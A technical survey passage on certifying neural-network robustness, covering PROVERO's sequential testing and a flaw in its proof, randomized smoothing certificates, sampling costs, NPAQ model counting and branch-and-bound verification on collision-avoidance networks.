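Wide intervals are cheap because N falls with the square of the width. PROVERO therefore begins with the widest interval on each side of the threshold:

- A *proving* interval starts as (0, θ). A "Yes" here shows that p is below θ, so PROVERO returns "Yes". It ignores a "No".
- A *refuting* interval starts as (θ + η, 1). A "No" here shows that p is above θ + η, so PROVERO returns "No". It ignores a "Yes".

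If neither test is conclusive, PROVERO halves both intervals by moving their outer ends towards the threshold, then tests again with new samples. It stops testing an interval once its width has shrunk to η. When both intervals have reached that width, PROVERO runs the tester on (θ, θ + η) and returns the tester's answer.

Halving limits the number of tests to

n = 3 + log₂(θ/η) + log₂((1 − θ − η)/η),

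with any negative logarithm replaced by zero. Each test runs with failure probability δ/n. A wrong final answer requires a wrong answer from at least one test, so by the union bound its probability is at most δ, provided that the Chernoff bounds hold for each test.

In the paper's main example, θ = 0.1, η = 0.001 and δ = 0.01. Direct estimation needs 55 million samples, while PROVERO returns "No" after 4,246 when p = 0.3. By the printed formulas, the first two refuting tests take 37 and 96 samples. Most of the samples go to proving tests, which a network with p = 0.3 has almost no chance of passing. The second of these tests takes 2,110 samples.

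The table compares the methods on this example. Apart from the two figures from the paper, the numbers are calculations from the formulas above.

| Method | Draws to answer "No" when p = 0.3 |
|---|---|
| Estimation, Chernoff bound in the PROVERO paper | over 55 million |
| Estimation, one-sided Hoeffding bound | 9.2 million |
| PROVERO | 4,246 |
| Wald's test of 0.1 against 0.101 | about 2,090 on average |
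| Confidence sequence, checked after every draw | about 45 on average |
| Lower limit for any sequential test | about 29 on average |

Wald's test is slow here because it compares two nearly equal values, so each violation raises Λ by only 1%. A confidence sequence accounts for all alternatives, including those near 0.3. Every method needs many draws when p is close to the threshold. With p = 0.1005, halfway across the margin, Wald's test takes about 1.9 million draws on average.

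### PROVERO's evaluation and the comparison with ERAN

Baluta and colleagues tested PROVERO on 38 networks. Of these, 33 classify handwritten digits from MNIST and have up to about 90,000 hidden units, while five classify ImageNet photographs and have 15 to 50 million. They sampled perturbations uniformly within several radii of each image, which gave 36,971 cases. PROVERO finished within 600 seconds per case on MNIST and 2,000 seconds on ImageNet. It returned "Yes" or "No" in more than 95% of the MNIST cases and more than 98% of the ImageNet cases.

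The PROVERO paper compares its method with ERAN, a deterministic verifier that tries to prove that no perturbation in the region changes the label. ERAN timed out on all five ImageNet networks. On the MNIST networks, the version of ERAN that could be run was inconclusive for more than half of the images at radii above 0.05. PROVERO gave a definite answer in more than 95% of the cases that ERAN did not resolve.

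PROVERO gives definite answers more often than ERAN because it answers an easier question. ERAN's "verified" means that the region contains no violation, whereas PROVERO's "Yes" allows a violation rate of up to θ + η. The paper also notes that PROVERO said "Yes" whenever ERAN did. If ERAN was right, this was guaranteed, because PROVERO never answers "No" when it samples no violations.

The paper reports that PROVERO needed 687 times fewer samples than direct estimation on the MNIST networks at θ = 0.0001, η = 0.001 and δ = 0.01. This reduction comes mainly from the tester's formula, which requires fewer samples when θ is small, while the estimation baseline allows for every possible p. Stopping early contributed little, since the median run took 83,121 samples, exactly the total that the printed formulas give for running all ten refuting tests and then the final one. A single test on (θ,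 θ + η) with the whole of δ would have taken 18,996, so for networks that pass, the preliminary tests only added samples.

### A gap in the soundness proof

The proof depends on the paper's Lemma 4.1, whose upper-tail inequality is

Pr[p̂ ≥ μ + η] ≤ exp(−Nη²/(3μ)),

where μ is the true rate and η stands for any deviation between 0 and 1. This is a standard Chernoff bound when the deviation is no larger than μ. For larger deviations it can fail, and PROVERO's first refuting tests rely on it there.

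The paper does not calculate the effect, but its formulas make the calculation possible. With θ = η = 0.001 and δ = 0.01, the values that Baluta and colleagues used for their robustness measure and for some ImageNet tests, the first refuting interval is (0.002, 1). Its sample size is 17 (16.01 rounded up), and its cut-off is 0.054. One violation in 17 draws is a rate of 0.059, which is enough for a "No". If p = 0.002, the lemma puts the probability of that false "No" below 0.08%, but the actual probability is 1 − 0.998¹⁷, or 3.3%.

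A network with p = 0.001 should receive a "Yes" with probability at least 99%. The first test alone rejects it with probability 1 − 0.999¹⁷, or 1.7% (1.6% if the tool rounds down to 16 draws). The later refuting tests raise the total probability of rejection to about 2.0%, twice the permitted error.

The false "No" rate varies with the settings. For a network exactly at the threshold, the same calculation gives a rate of about 0.5% at θ = 0.0001 and η = 0.001, and below 0.01% at θ = η = 0.01. The 1% guarantee holds in both cases, although the printed proof does not establish it.

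False "Yes" answers are unaffected, because their bound uses the lower tail, where the inequality is valid. PROVERO therefore still gives the stated protection to users who rely on it to approve a network. A simple repair is to compute the "No" cut-off of each refuting test from exact binomial probabilities. In the example, to answer "No", the first test would then need two violations in 17 draws, which has a probability of 0.05% at p = 0.002, within that test's share of δ.

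The sample sizes in this calculation match the tool's reported behaviour. Besides the median of 83,121, the paper reports 20,753 samples for PixelDP, a classifier that adds random noise to its computations, and the formulas give exactly that total for a full run at θ = η = 0.01. In the printed tester, the limits for "Yes" and "No" coincide, so it can never return "None". The evaluation does report "None" results, so the software may use different cut-offs. The project page, *Sampling-based Quantitative Verfication for DNNs*, lists no correction.

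### Anytime-valid certification since 2025

*ProCerDCL* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) replaced PROVERO's series of tests with a single sequential test. It returns "Yes" when the upper confidence bound falls to θ, "No" when the lower bound rises above θ + η, and "None" if neither happens before a maximum number of draws. The bounds come either from Clopper–Pearson intervals that split δ across the planned checks or from a confidence sequence. PROVERO's sample-size formula is used only to set the maximum number of draws, so the proof does not depend on the faulty inequality.

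The new guarantee is also stricter. A "Yes" is wrong whenever p exceeds θ, and a "No" is wrong whenever p is at most θ + η, so "None" is the only correct answer inside the margin. Each kind of error has probability at most δ, but there is no limit on how often the tester returns "None".

In searches for the largest radius that passes, on 50 images in each of four settings, PROVERO used 3.6 to 4.2 times as many draws as the new test, depending on the setting and the type of bound the test used. Part of this difference arises because the new test can abstain. When Li and colleagues forced it to answer under PROVERO's weaker definition, PROVERO used 2.3 to 2.4 times as many draws. They also ran the new test 1,000 times at each of 12 known violation rates. It never answered "Yes" in 5,000 runs above the margin or "No" in 5,000 runs below it, and it gave one definite answer in 2,000 runs inside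 the margin.

The tool's main purpose is to check *compilers*, programs that convert a trained network into faster code. A violation is an input on which the original and compiled networks predict different labels. In one case, a compiler bug swapped one method of image interpolation for another. The tool rejected the faulty version around all 30 test images, after a median of about 1,000 draws, and approved the repaired version around all 30. Across 840 image-compiler combinations at θ = 0.001, it returned 817 "Yes", 19 "None" and 4 "No".

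A valid stopping rule within each test does not control the overall error of a search that runs many tests. The radius searches run at most 22 to 32 separate tests, depending on the setting, each with δ = 0.01. The union bound then guarantees only 68% to 78% confidence for the whole search. Dividing δ among the tests restores 99% confidence but takes about one and a half times as many draws. PROVERO's searches for a largest radius have the same problem.

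This division is unnecessary when the claims are nested. *Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values* (2026) monitors a control system as it runs and tests a grid of candidate limits on a measured loss. An *e-value* is a non-negative measure of evidence whose expected value is at most 1 if the hypothesis under test is true, so Ville's inequality applies to a running product of such values. The claims are nested because a loss that stays below one limit also stays below every larger limit. The method uses this nesting to hold the probability of any false certification across the whole grid to at most δ, whereas a union bound over M candidates would allow Mδ.

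A certificate for one radius does not carry over to a smaller radius, because the violation rate can fall as the region grows. Li and colleagues give an example with a single input centred on 0, where the violations are the points at a distance between 1 and 2 from the centre. Half of the region within radius 2 violates the property, but only 5% of the region within radius 20 does.

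## Worst-case robustness certificates from randomized smoothing

Counting violations on random inputs bounds how often random perturbations change a network's answer, but an attacker doesn't choose perturbations at random. *Randomized smoothing* uses the same kind of counting to support a claim about every perturbation within a radius r. The certificate applies to a new classifier that takes a majority vote of the network's answers on noisy copies of the input, not to the network itself.

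### The smoothed classifier

Let f be the trained network, called the *base network*. The *smoothed classifier* g adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel of an input x and returns the label that f is most likely to give:

g(x) = the class c with the largest Pr[f(x + ε) = c], where ε ~ N(0, σ²I).

The vote removes the main obstacle to proving anything from samples, which is that any number of random tests can miss a single violating point or a tiny cluster of them. Such points barely affect the vote. Moving x slightly barely changes the distribution of its noisy copies, so each class's share of the vote changes gradually. If one class has a large lead, a small movement can't remove it.

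Distance here is Euclidean, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, with pixel values scaled between 0 and 1. An attacker limited to a distance of 1.0 could change one pixel from black to white, or 1,000 pixels by 8 of the 255 brightness levels each.

### The theorem and why it holds

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, worked out exactly how far the lead reaches. Suppose the top class has probability at least p_low under the noise, and every other class has probability at most p_high, which is no larger than p_low. Then g returns the same class for every input closer to x than

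r = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_low) − Φ⁻¹(p_high)).

Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. The other classes together have at most 1 − p_low, so a certifier can set p_high to that value. When p_low is above one half, the formula becomes

r = σΦ⁻¹(p_low).

For the proof, take a shift of length d away from x. All that is known about f is that the noisy copies it assigns to the top class have probability at least p_low when the noise is centred on x. The proof looks for the base network that satisfies this condition and loses the most votes after the shift. Such a network gives the top class to the points that become relatively less likely when the centre moves. Both Gaussians have the same spread, so how much a point gains or loses depends only on its position along the direction of the shift. The worst network is therefore a linear one, with a flat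 boundary at right angles to the shift, at distance σΦ⁻¹(p_low) from x. After the shift, its top class keeps a probability of

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_low) − d/σ),

which stays above one half as long as d < σΦ⁻¹(p_low). Every other base network does at least as well.

For example, with σ = 0.5 and p_low = 0.99, the top class keeps at least 91% of the vote under a shift of 0.5 and at least 63% under a shift of 1.0. The guarantee holds only for shifts smaller than 1.16.

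The argument applies to f of any size or architecture. Cohen and colleagues also proved that r is the largest radius anyone can certify from the class probabilities alone, because with a linear base network the vote would change just beyond r. Real networks aren't linear, so a smoothed classifier may be robust beyond r. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) derives larger radii by also using a bound on how fast the classifier's output can change near the input.

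### The certification procedure

For a neural network, nobody can compute the class probabilities exactly, so the certifier has to sample them. The procedure that Cohen and colleagues introduced has three steps:

1. Run f on a small number of noisy copies, typically 100, and choose the most frequent class.
2. Run f on a much larger number n of new noisy copies, typically 100,000. Count how many receive the chosen class, and compute a one-sided Clopper–Pearson lower bound p_low at confidence 1 − δ.
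3. If p_low is above one half, return the class and the radius σΦ⁻¹(p_low). Otherwise, abstain.

With probability at least 1 − δ over the procedure's random samples, if it returns a class and a radius, g gives that class everywhere within that radius of the input. The claim has no threshold θ.

The second step is an ordinary test of a violation rate, where inputs are drawn from the Gaussian around x and a violation is a noisy copy that gets a different label. The lower bound p_low is one minus the upper bound on this rate, and the theorem converts it into a statement about every point in the ball.

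The two samples must be separate because the Clopper–Pearson bound assumes that the tester chose the event before seeing the data. Suppose f gives two labels at some input, each with probability one half, so no radius is justified. With δ = 0.001, a certifier that fixes the label beforehand wrongly certifies a radius only if that label is heavily over-represented in the second sample, which happens at most 0.1% of the time. A certifier that picks the more frequent label and bounds its probability on the same sample makes this error if either label is heavily over-represented, so its error probability is almost 0.2%.

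An unrepresentative first sample is much less harmful. If it selects the wrong class, that class has a true probability of at most one half, so the second step abstains with probability at least 1 − δ. The first sample can therefore be small.

Recent work keeps the same separation. *Double Down on Defense* (2026) smooths a system for recognising altered copies of known images and draws independent noise for the two steps. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (2026) extends smoothing to sequences of control decisions and gives the general rule, which is to either fix the event independently of the samples or use a bound that holds for all candidate events at once.

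### What error control changes

Suppose every noisy copy gets the same label. The lower bound is then δ^(1/n), as in the zero-violation rule, and the radius is

r = σΦ⁻¹(δ^(1/n)).

The table gives the result for σ = 0.5 and δ = 0.001.

| Noisy copies, all agreeing | p_low | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 1.91 |

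If a tester used the observed share of the vote instead, p would be 1 in every row. Φ⁻¹(1) is infinite, so under the formula the classifier would count as robust to any change, even after 100 copies.

This mistake can be common. If the true probability of the top class is 0.999, all 1,000 copies agree in about 37% of runs. The theorem supports a radius of 1.55 for that probability. In those runs, the certifier returns 1.23, which is smaller than necessary but valid, while the plain estimate is infinite.

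The correction changes the radius only slightly when many copies disagree. If 99,000 of 100,000 copies agree, the certified radius is 1.145, compared with 1.163 from the plain estimate.

Controlling the error limits the radius that can be certified, however robust the network is. This limit grows very slowly with n, the number of noisy copies. Doubling it from 1.91 to 3.81 at the same noise level σ would take more than 500 trillion copies. Increasing σ raises the limit proportionally, but it also makes the images harder to classify, so fewer of them keep a clear majority.

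### What the confidence covers

The δ covers only the certifier's noise draws. If the certifier could compute the vote exactly, the certificate would be a deterministic guarantee.

The certificate covers the smoothed classifier g, not the base network f. A change of a few brightness levels may still flip f's answer on an image for which g has a large certified radius. *Position* (2025), which argues that certified robustness does not yet imply security, describes the model as "re-construed" as a smoothed classifier. A company that certifies g but deploys a single pass of f has no guarantee for what it deployed.

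Because g can't be computed exactly, Cohen and colleagues also use sampling for prediction. Their prediction procedure runs f on n noisy copies of the input and compares the counts of the two leading classes with a binomial test. It returns the leading class if the difference is significant and abstains otherwise. The probability of returning a class other than g's is at most δ. If the error rates for certification and prediction are both set to 0.001, then by the union bound there is at most a 0.2% chance that either the certificate or one later prediction is wrong. This bound also requires that the attacker can't know the noise in advance, a condition that Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026) state explicitly in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*

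On unaltered ImageNet photographs with σ = 0.25, the prediction procedure abstained 12% of the time with 100 copies and 1% of the time with 10,000. An attacker can make abstention much more common without leaving the certified ball. In the example with p_low = 0.99 and a radius of 1.16, a shift of 1.0 can reduce the top class's share of the vote to 63%. With two classes, δ = 0.001 and 100 copies, the procedure abstains unless the leading class gets at least 67 votes, so it would abstain more than 75% of the time. With 1,000 copies, it would almost never abstain.

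A tester can guard against this by certifying a smaller radius within which the top class keeps a share of at least q instead of one half. The same proof gives the radius σ(Φ⁻¹(p_low) − Φ⁻¹(q)), and *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* uses a formula of this form. For q = 0.75, the radius in the example falls from 1.16 to 0.83, and a prediction from 100 noisy copies abstains at most about 3% of the time within that radius.

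A certificate also doesn't show that the label is right. As Brau and colleagues point out, a model that is confidently wrong at an input is certified to remain wrong nearby. Zargarbashi and colleagues certified 70% of images at a radius of 0.14, using a standard ImageNet network and σ = 0.5. Of all the images, 56% were certified and correctly labelled, and 14% were certified with the wrong label.

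Researchers therefore report *certified accuracy*, the share of test images that the certifier labels correctly and certifies at a given radius. This figure also has sampling error from the choice of test images, which δ doesn't include. Cohen and colleagues measured 49% at radius 0.5 on 500 ImageNet images. If those images were a random sample, the 95% Clopper–Pearson interval for the population would be about 44% to 54%.

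### Current accuracy

The theorem holds for any base network, but the certificates are useful only if the network can classify noisy images. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) compared ImageNet networks trained with and without noise at σ = 0.5. At radius 0.5, certified accuracy was 45.4% with noise training and 0.2% without it.

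Later systems clean up each noisy copy with a *diffusion model*, an image generator trained to remove noise, then pass the result to a large classifier. Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, measured this approach on ImageNet with 10,000 copies per image and δ = 0.001. The table compares their results with those from 2019, which used 100,000 copies and the best σ for each radius.

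| Certified accuracy on ImageNet (%) | r = 0.5 | r = 1.0 | r = 1.5 | r = 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues, 2019 | 49 | 37 | – | 19 |
| Denoising, σ = 0.5 | 64.4 | 52.4 | 34.8 | 0.0 |
| Denoising, σ = 1.0 | 47.8 | 37.4 | 29.4 | 24.0 |
| Multiscale, σ chosen per image | 55.8 | 41.0 | 30.8 | 25.2 |
| Dual smoothing, σ chosen per image | 60.6 | 48.0 | 33.6 | 17.0 |

The zero at radius 2.0 results from the limited number of samples. With σ = 0.5 and 10,000 copies, no image can receive a radius above 1.60, even if the classifier gives every copy the same label. Using 100,000 copies would raise this maximum only to 1.91. On CIFAR-10, which has smaller images, the results for σ = 0.25 fall from 35% at radius 0.75 to zero at 1.0 because the maximum radius is 0.80.

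Dual smoothing, proposed by Sun and colleagues, tries to avoid the choice between small and large σ by predicting a suitable noise level for each image. The theorem requires σ to be the same throughout the ball, so the method certifies the predicted noise level with a second smoothed classifier. Each certificate has failure probability δ/2, and the final radius is the smaller of their two radii. The paper's main reported gains on ImageNet, 9% to 17%, are relative improvements over Multiscale, an earlier method that tries several noise levels. A fixed σ of 0.5 still did better than both methods at radii up to 1.5. Dual smoothing beats that baseline at radius 2.0, where the fixed level can certify nothing.

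Published figures also vary between groups. Zargarbashi and colleagues used a similar denoising system, also with σ = 0.5 and 10,000 copies, and measured 51.6% at radius 0.5 instead of 64.4%. The certifier's sampling error is far too small to explain the gap, which must come from differences in the models, their settings or the test images.

Deterministic methods still have lower certified accuracy than smoothing. At radius 0.14, the best deterministic result that Zargarbashi and colleagues list for ImageNet is 41.2%, compared with 56.1% for smoothing with 2,000 copies. But the deterministic certificate needs only one pass through its network and has no failure probability δ.

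### Sampling cost

In 2019, certifying one ImageNet image with 100,000 noisy copies took 110 seconds on a single graphics processor. Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues (2026) calculate in *RRISE* that certifying 50,000 images at this rate would take more than 1,500 processor-hours. Certification is still slow on newer hardware, partly because the networks have grown. Lin and colleagues measured 123.5 seconds per ImageNet image on a data-centre processor. On a Raspberry Pi 4, a cheap single-board computer, certifying one CIFAR-10 image took more than 11 minutes even with a small network.

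Many recent papers draw fewer copies. Sun and colleagues used 10,000, which took 14 seconds per image for ordinary smoothing and 23 seconds for their dual method. *AdaptDel* (2025), which certifies text classifiers by deleting random words, uses 1,000 copies to choose the class and 4,000 to bound its probability. Drawing fewer copies leaves δ unchanged but lowers the largest radius that can be certified.

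### Fewer samples at the same δ

Most evaluations only test whether an image is robust at one chosen radius r₀. By the theorem, it is if the top class has a probability above Φ(r₀/σ). The certifier only needs to test the probability against this threshold, so it can stop sampling early. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (Voráček, 2024) applies confidence sequences to this test.

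With σ = 1 and r₀ = 0.5, the threshold is 0.69. If 95% of noisy copies agree, any sequential test with δ = 0.001 needs at least about 33 copies on average. Images with agreement rates near the threshold need far more. On CIFAR-10, Voráček's sequential test used an average of 531 copies per image at radius 0.5 and about 2,100 at radius 2, compared with the usual 100,000.

A simpler version checks a Clopper–Pearson interval only when the number of copies reaches a power of two, and allows the k-th check a failure probability of δ/(k(k + 1)). At radius 0.5, it needed 635 copies, while an earlier method with planned checks at 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 120,000 copies, each with δ/4, needed 1,976.

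Lin and colleagues later timed Voráček's method on ImageNet. It reduced the time per image from 123.5 to 24.9 seconds, and certified accuracy at radius 0.5 was 45.6%, compared with 45.4% for the standard procedure. The saving depends on the question having a yes/no answer. Confidence sequences still needed almost 200,000 noisy copies per image on average to narrow the class probability to an interval 0.01 wide.

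Voráček also improved the bound for a fixed sample. The Clopper–Pearson bound p_low is at most δ^(1/n), the value it takes when all copies agree, so it is never wrong for a class whose true probability is higher than that. The improved version draws a random number W between 0 and 1 and uses it to raise the bound so that the error rate is exactly δ. When all copies agree, the bound becomes (δ/W)^(1/n). With 100,000 copies, δ = 0.001, σ = 0.5 and W = 0.5, the radius grows only from 1.91 to 1.92. But if W is at most δ, which happens in one run in a thousand, the bound reaches 1 and the radius is infinite. The procedure still meets its stated error rate, even though the sample can't justify an infinite radius.

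Later work extends these tools. *Enhanced Estimation Techniques for Certified Radii in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) applies confidence sequences to classifiers that average the network's scores instead of counting votes. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* groups classes to get tighter intervals at the same confidence.

Some methods take less computation but change the claim. Park et al. and Zargarbashi et al. replace most of the sampling with a calibrated predictor whose error rate holds on average over future images. Lin et al. sample from a fitted approximation of the network's noisy outputs, so their δ does not include the approximation error.

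## Counting and bounding violating inputs without plain sampling

Random testing needs very many draws to find rare violations. A verifier with access to the network's weights can instead use them to locate the violations. One approach translates the network into a logical formula and estimates how many solutions the formula has, which gives a claim with controlled error. The other divides the input region into pieces and proves each piece safe or unsafe, which gives a deterministic guarantee. Both work only on small networks or networks with few inputs.

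### From a network to a formula

NPAQ, the counting tool that Baluta and colleagues introduced in 2019, handles *binarized* networks, whose weights are +1 or −1 and whose neurons have only two outputs. If the inputs are also bits, each neuron's output depends only on whether at least a certain number of its inputs have the right value. In the paper's worked example, the numerical constants of a three-input neuron reduce to the condition that at least two of the inputs are 1.

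NPAQ writes each condition as a Boolean formula, joins the formulas for all the neurons, and adds the property. A *solution* is an assignment of true or false to every variable that makes the combined formula true. The formula is set up so that the input bits of every solution form a violating input. A *SAT solver*, a program that searches for solutions to Boolean formulas, can then find violations or prove that there are none.

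To count violations, the formula must preserve how many there are, not only whether one exists. The paper illustrates this with a network that has three input bits and outputs 1 only if x₃ = 1 and at least one of x₁ and x₂ is 1. An attacker wants the network to output 0 whenever x₃ = 1. In the original network, this happens for one input, 001. After the attacker removes one connection, it also happens for 011. A solver that only checks for existence returns "yes" for both networks, but the count rises from one to two.

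The translation can also distort the count. The altered network contains a neuron with the condition x₁ + x₃ ≥ 2, which only x₁ = x₃ = 1 satisfies. NPAQ encodes this condition as a small sorting circuit with two extra variables, y₁ and y₂, and requires y₂ to be 1. The formula leaves y₁ free to be 0 or 1, so it correctly shows that the condition can be met but has two solutions instead of one. Ten independent free variables would multiply the count by 1,024.

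NPAQ avoids this by counting distinct settings of the input bits and ignoring the extra variables. The count is correct if every violating input extends to at least one solution, and the input bits of every solution form a violating input. Baluta and colleagues call this relation *equi-witnessability*. They prove that it still holds when formulas are joined, so it is enough to check the encoding of each condition separately.

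### Counting by hashing

Listing every solution is impossible when there are trillions of them. NPAQ therefore passes the formula to ApproxMC3, an existing program that divides the solutions into random cells and counts one cell. This method, *hash-based approximate counting*, works as follows:

1. Ask the SAT solver to list solutions up to a preset limit. If it runs out before reaching the limit, the count is exact.
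2. Otherwise, add a random parity constraint. Choose a random subset of the input bits and require the number of 1s among them to be even or odd, as decided by a coin flip. About half of the solutions satisfy this constraint.
3. Keep adding constraints until few enough solutions remain to list. If 50 remain after 20 constraints, the estimate is 50 × 2²⁰, or about 52 million.
4. Repeat with new random constraints and take the median of the estimates.

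After m constraints, each solution has a probability of 2⁻ᵐ of being in the cell, and for any two different solutions these events are independent. The number of solutions in the cell therefore has a variance no larger than its mean μ. By Chebyshev's inequality, the probability that it differs from μ by a fraction t or more is at most 1/(t²μ). A count that differs from μ by less than 44% is within a factor of 1.8 of it, so when μ is 20, the estimate is bad at most about 25% of the time. The median is bad only if at least half of the repetitions are, and the probability of this falls exponentially with the number of repetitions. The full proof also has to account for the program choosing m while it runs.

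If R is the true number of violating inputs and r the estimate, NPAQ guarantees

Pr[R/(1 + ε) ≤ r ≤ (1 + ε)R] ≥ 1 − δ.

This guarantee bounds the relative error, and the probability δ comes from the random parity constraints, not from test inputs. The accuracy doesn't depend on how rare violations are, because the solver searches for them instead of relying on random draws to find them. In the experiments, the share of violating inputs had little effect on the running time.

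### What NPAQ could count

Baluta and colleagues tested 84 networks with 6,280 to 51,410 parameters. Some classified images of handwritten digits, reduced to 10 × 10 black-and-white pixels, and others predicted income from 66 binary features. The networks and properties gave 1,056 formulas, and NPAQ solved 1,025 of them (97.1%), each within 24 hours. Of the 31 failures, 27 involved the largest architecture, which has three hidden blocks.

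These runs used ε = 0.8 and δ = 0.2. If 1,000 inputs violate the property, the estimate is between 556 and 1,800 with a probability of at least 80%. By the Chebyshev argument, reducing ε from 0.8 to 0.1 requires about 24 times as many solutions per cell, and runs on three test formulas took 16 times as long on average. Also reducing δ from 0.2 to 0.01 raised the time for two of these formulas from about 3 hours to 15 hours, and the third timed out.

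The actual errors were probably much smaller than the guarantee allows, since the counts for these three formulas changed by at most about 10% between settings. But some of the paper's conclusions need more accuracy than the guarantee provides. The paper reports that training on altered images increased the number of adversarial inputs in 11 of 16 comparisons. The largest increase, from 518 to 961, was less than a factor of two, but two estimates that may each be off by a factor of 1.8 are certain to be in the right order only if they differ by a factor of more than 3.2.

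An exact answer was available in this case because the comparison allowed at most two of the 100 pixels to change. That gives only 5,051 possible images around each original, and a computer can test them all almost instantly.

The violations in these experiments were also common enough for random testing. In the robustness tests, the networks misclassified 10% to 39% of the altered images on average. At a rate of 10%, 100 random draws would meet NPAQ's default guarantee. The lowest rate in the experiments on tampered networks was 0.15%, and about 7,000 draws would be enough there. NPAQ has the advantage of needing no prior assumption about the rate, but the experiments don't show how well it works on violations that random tests would miss.

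NPAQ also gives every input in the region the same weight. Baluta and colleagues suggest weighted counting for other distributions but leave it to future work.

### Why counting is hard

Baluta and colleagues prove that counting violating inputs exactly is *#P-hard*, even for binarized networks. It is at least as hard as every problem in #P, the class of problems that involve counting solutions that are easy to check. The proof turns a Boolean formula into a network. One neuron for each clause switches on if at least one of the clause's terms is true, and an output neuron switches on if all the clause neurons are on. The inputs with output 1 correspond to the formula's solutions, so a fast method for counting those inputs exactly would also count the formula's solutions.

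Approximate counting is easier than exact counting. With random hashing, the number of calls to a SAT solver grows only with the logarithm of the number of variables. Seinosuke Toda proved that a single call to an exact counter would be enough to solve any problem in the *polynomial hierarchy*, a family that extends well beyond satisfiability.

Each solver call can still take exponential time in the worst case, so NPAQ doesn't contradict the result that no polynomial-time method can guarantee a relative error for every network unless NP = RP. NPAQ guarantees the accuracy of any answer it returns but not how long it takes, and 31 formulas had no answer after a day.

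This result concerns the hardest possible networks, so a method may still be fast on the networks people train in practice. But any proof that a fast sampling method achieves a given relative error must include an additional assumption, such as a minimum value of p.

### Adding up proven regions

*Branch and bound* gives a range for p without any δ. Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2025), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound*, apply it to networks with ordinary real-valued weights. The method begins with a box that contains all the allowed inputs and computes guaranteed lower and upper limits on the violation score s(x) over the whole box. There are three possible results:

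- If the upper limit is below zero, the box contains no violations.
- If the lower limit is zero or above, every input in the box is a violation.
- Otherwise, the box is undecided, and the method splits it in two and examines each half.

At any stage, p is at least the total probability of the boxes proven to contain only violations, and at most 1 minus the total probability of the boxes proven safe. The gap between these bounds is the total probability of the undecided boxes.

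Suppose a network has one input x, uniform between 0 and 1, and s(x) = x − 0.9, so p = 0.1. The first split proves the lower half safe, which gives p ≤ 0.5. Two more splits lower this upper bound to 0.125. The fourth split proves that every input from 0.9375 to 1 is a violation, so p lies between 0.0625 and 0.125. Each further split halves the gap.

To find limits on s(x), the verifier passes the range of each input through the network layer by layer. The simplest version, *interval arithmetic*, tracks only the lowest and highest value of each neuron. If a and b are both between 0 and 1, it puts a − b between −1 and 1, even if a and b are always equal. Boetius and colleagues use CROWN, a tighter method that bounds each neuron by linear functions of the inputs. Both methods give limits that may be loose but are always correct in exact arithmetic, and the limits tighten as the boxes shrink.

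The method splits the most probable undecided boxes first, and its bounds are valid whenever it stops. Boetius and colleagues prove that, with suitable splitting rules, the bounds converge to p as long as s(x) = 0 has probability zero. The method requires a distribution for which one can calculate the probability of a box exactly. This includes distributions with independent variables, many models with dependent variables, and Gaussians. The paper doesn't account for floating-point rounding errors.

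The same bounds can verify fairness. Suppose a lender requires women's approval rate to be at least 80% of men's. If the method proves that women's rate is between 41% and 43% and men's is between 48% and 50%, the ratio is at least 0.82 and the requirement holds.

### Bounds on the collision-avoidance networks

Boetius and colleagues tested their method on networks from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for crewless aircraft. Each network has five inputs and six layers of 50 neurons. The table shows the proven range of p for one safety property under uniform inputs, after each of three running times on a desktop computer without a graphics processor. The exact values come from an earlier tool, ProVe_SLR, which ran on more powerful hardware. The last column shows the 99% Clopper–Pearson interval that 100,000 random tests would give if the number of violations equaled its expected value.

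| Network | 10 seconds | 1 minute | 1 hour | Exact p (time) | 100,000 random tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N4,3 | 0.17–2.92% | 0.61–2.26% | 1.12–1.75% | 1.43% (8 h 46 min) | 1.33–1.53% |
| N4,9 | 0.00–3.31% | 0.00–1.55% | 0.08–0.29% | 0.15% (12 h 21 min) | 0.12–0.18% |
| N5,8 | 0.90–4.13% | 1.55–3.10% | 1.97–2.57% | 2.20% (4 h 35 min) | 2.08–2.32% |

Random testing would give a narrower range in all three cases, and 100,000 runs of such a small network should take seconds. The hour of computation removes the 1% chance that the interval is wrong, which may be worthwhile for a network that controls aircraft.

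Rare violations are difficult for this method too. After a minute, the lower bound on p for N4,9 was still zero. After an hour, the upper bound was more than three times the lower one. The estimate of p has a small relative error only if the total probability of the undecided boxes is well below p.

### The limit on input dimension

Undecided boxes lie along the boundary between safe and unsafe inputs. Suppose a method divides the input space into equal cubes, each 1% as wide as the space. With two inputs, the boundary is a line that crosses roughly 100 cubes. With five inputs, it crosses about 100 million, and with nine, about 10¹⁶. Good splitting rules reduce these numbers, but they still grow exponentially with the number of inputs, so published tests use very few inputs.

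Boetius and colleagues replicated a robustness study on another ACAS Xu network in which only two of the five inputs varied. Their method took 21 seconds per problem on average, compared with 33 minutes for SpaceScanner, an earlier tool that ran on better hardware. On fairness problems with two or three inputs, their method took a median of 4 seconds, compared with 44 seconds for FairSquare, a verifier from 2017.

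To find the limits of their method, Boetius and colleagues used US census data to build benchmark problems with one to eight inputs. The method solved each problem with up to seven inputs in less than 30 minutes, but exceeded the one-hour time limit on the problem with eight. For the four-input problem, the running time was about the same for networks of ten neurons and of 10,000. They caution that the larger networks may not have had more complicated decision boundaries, since those networks were no more accurate.

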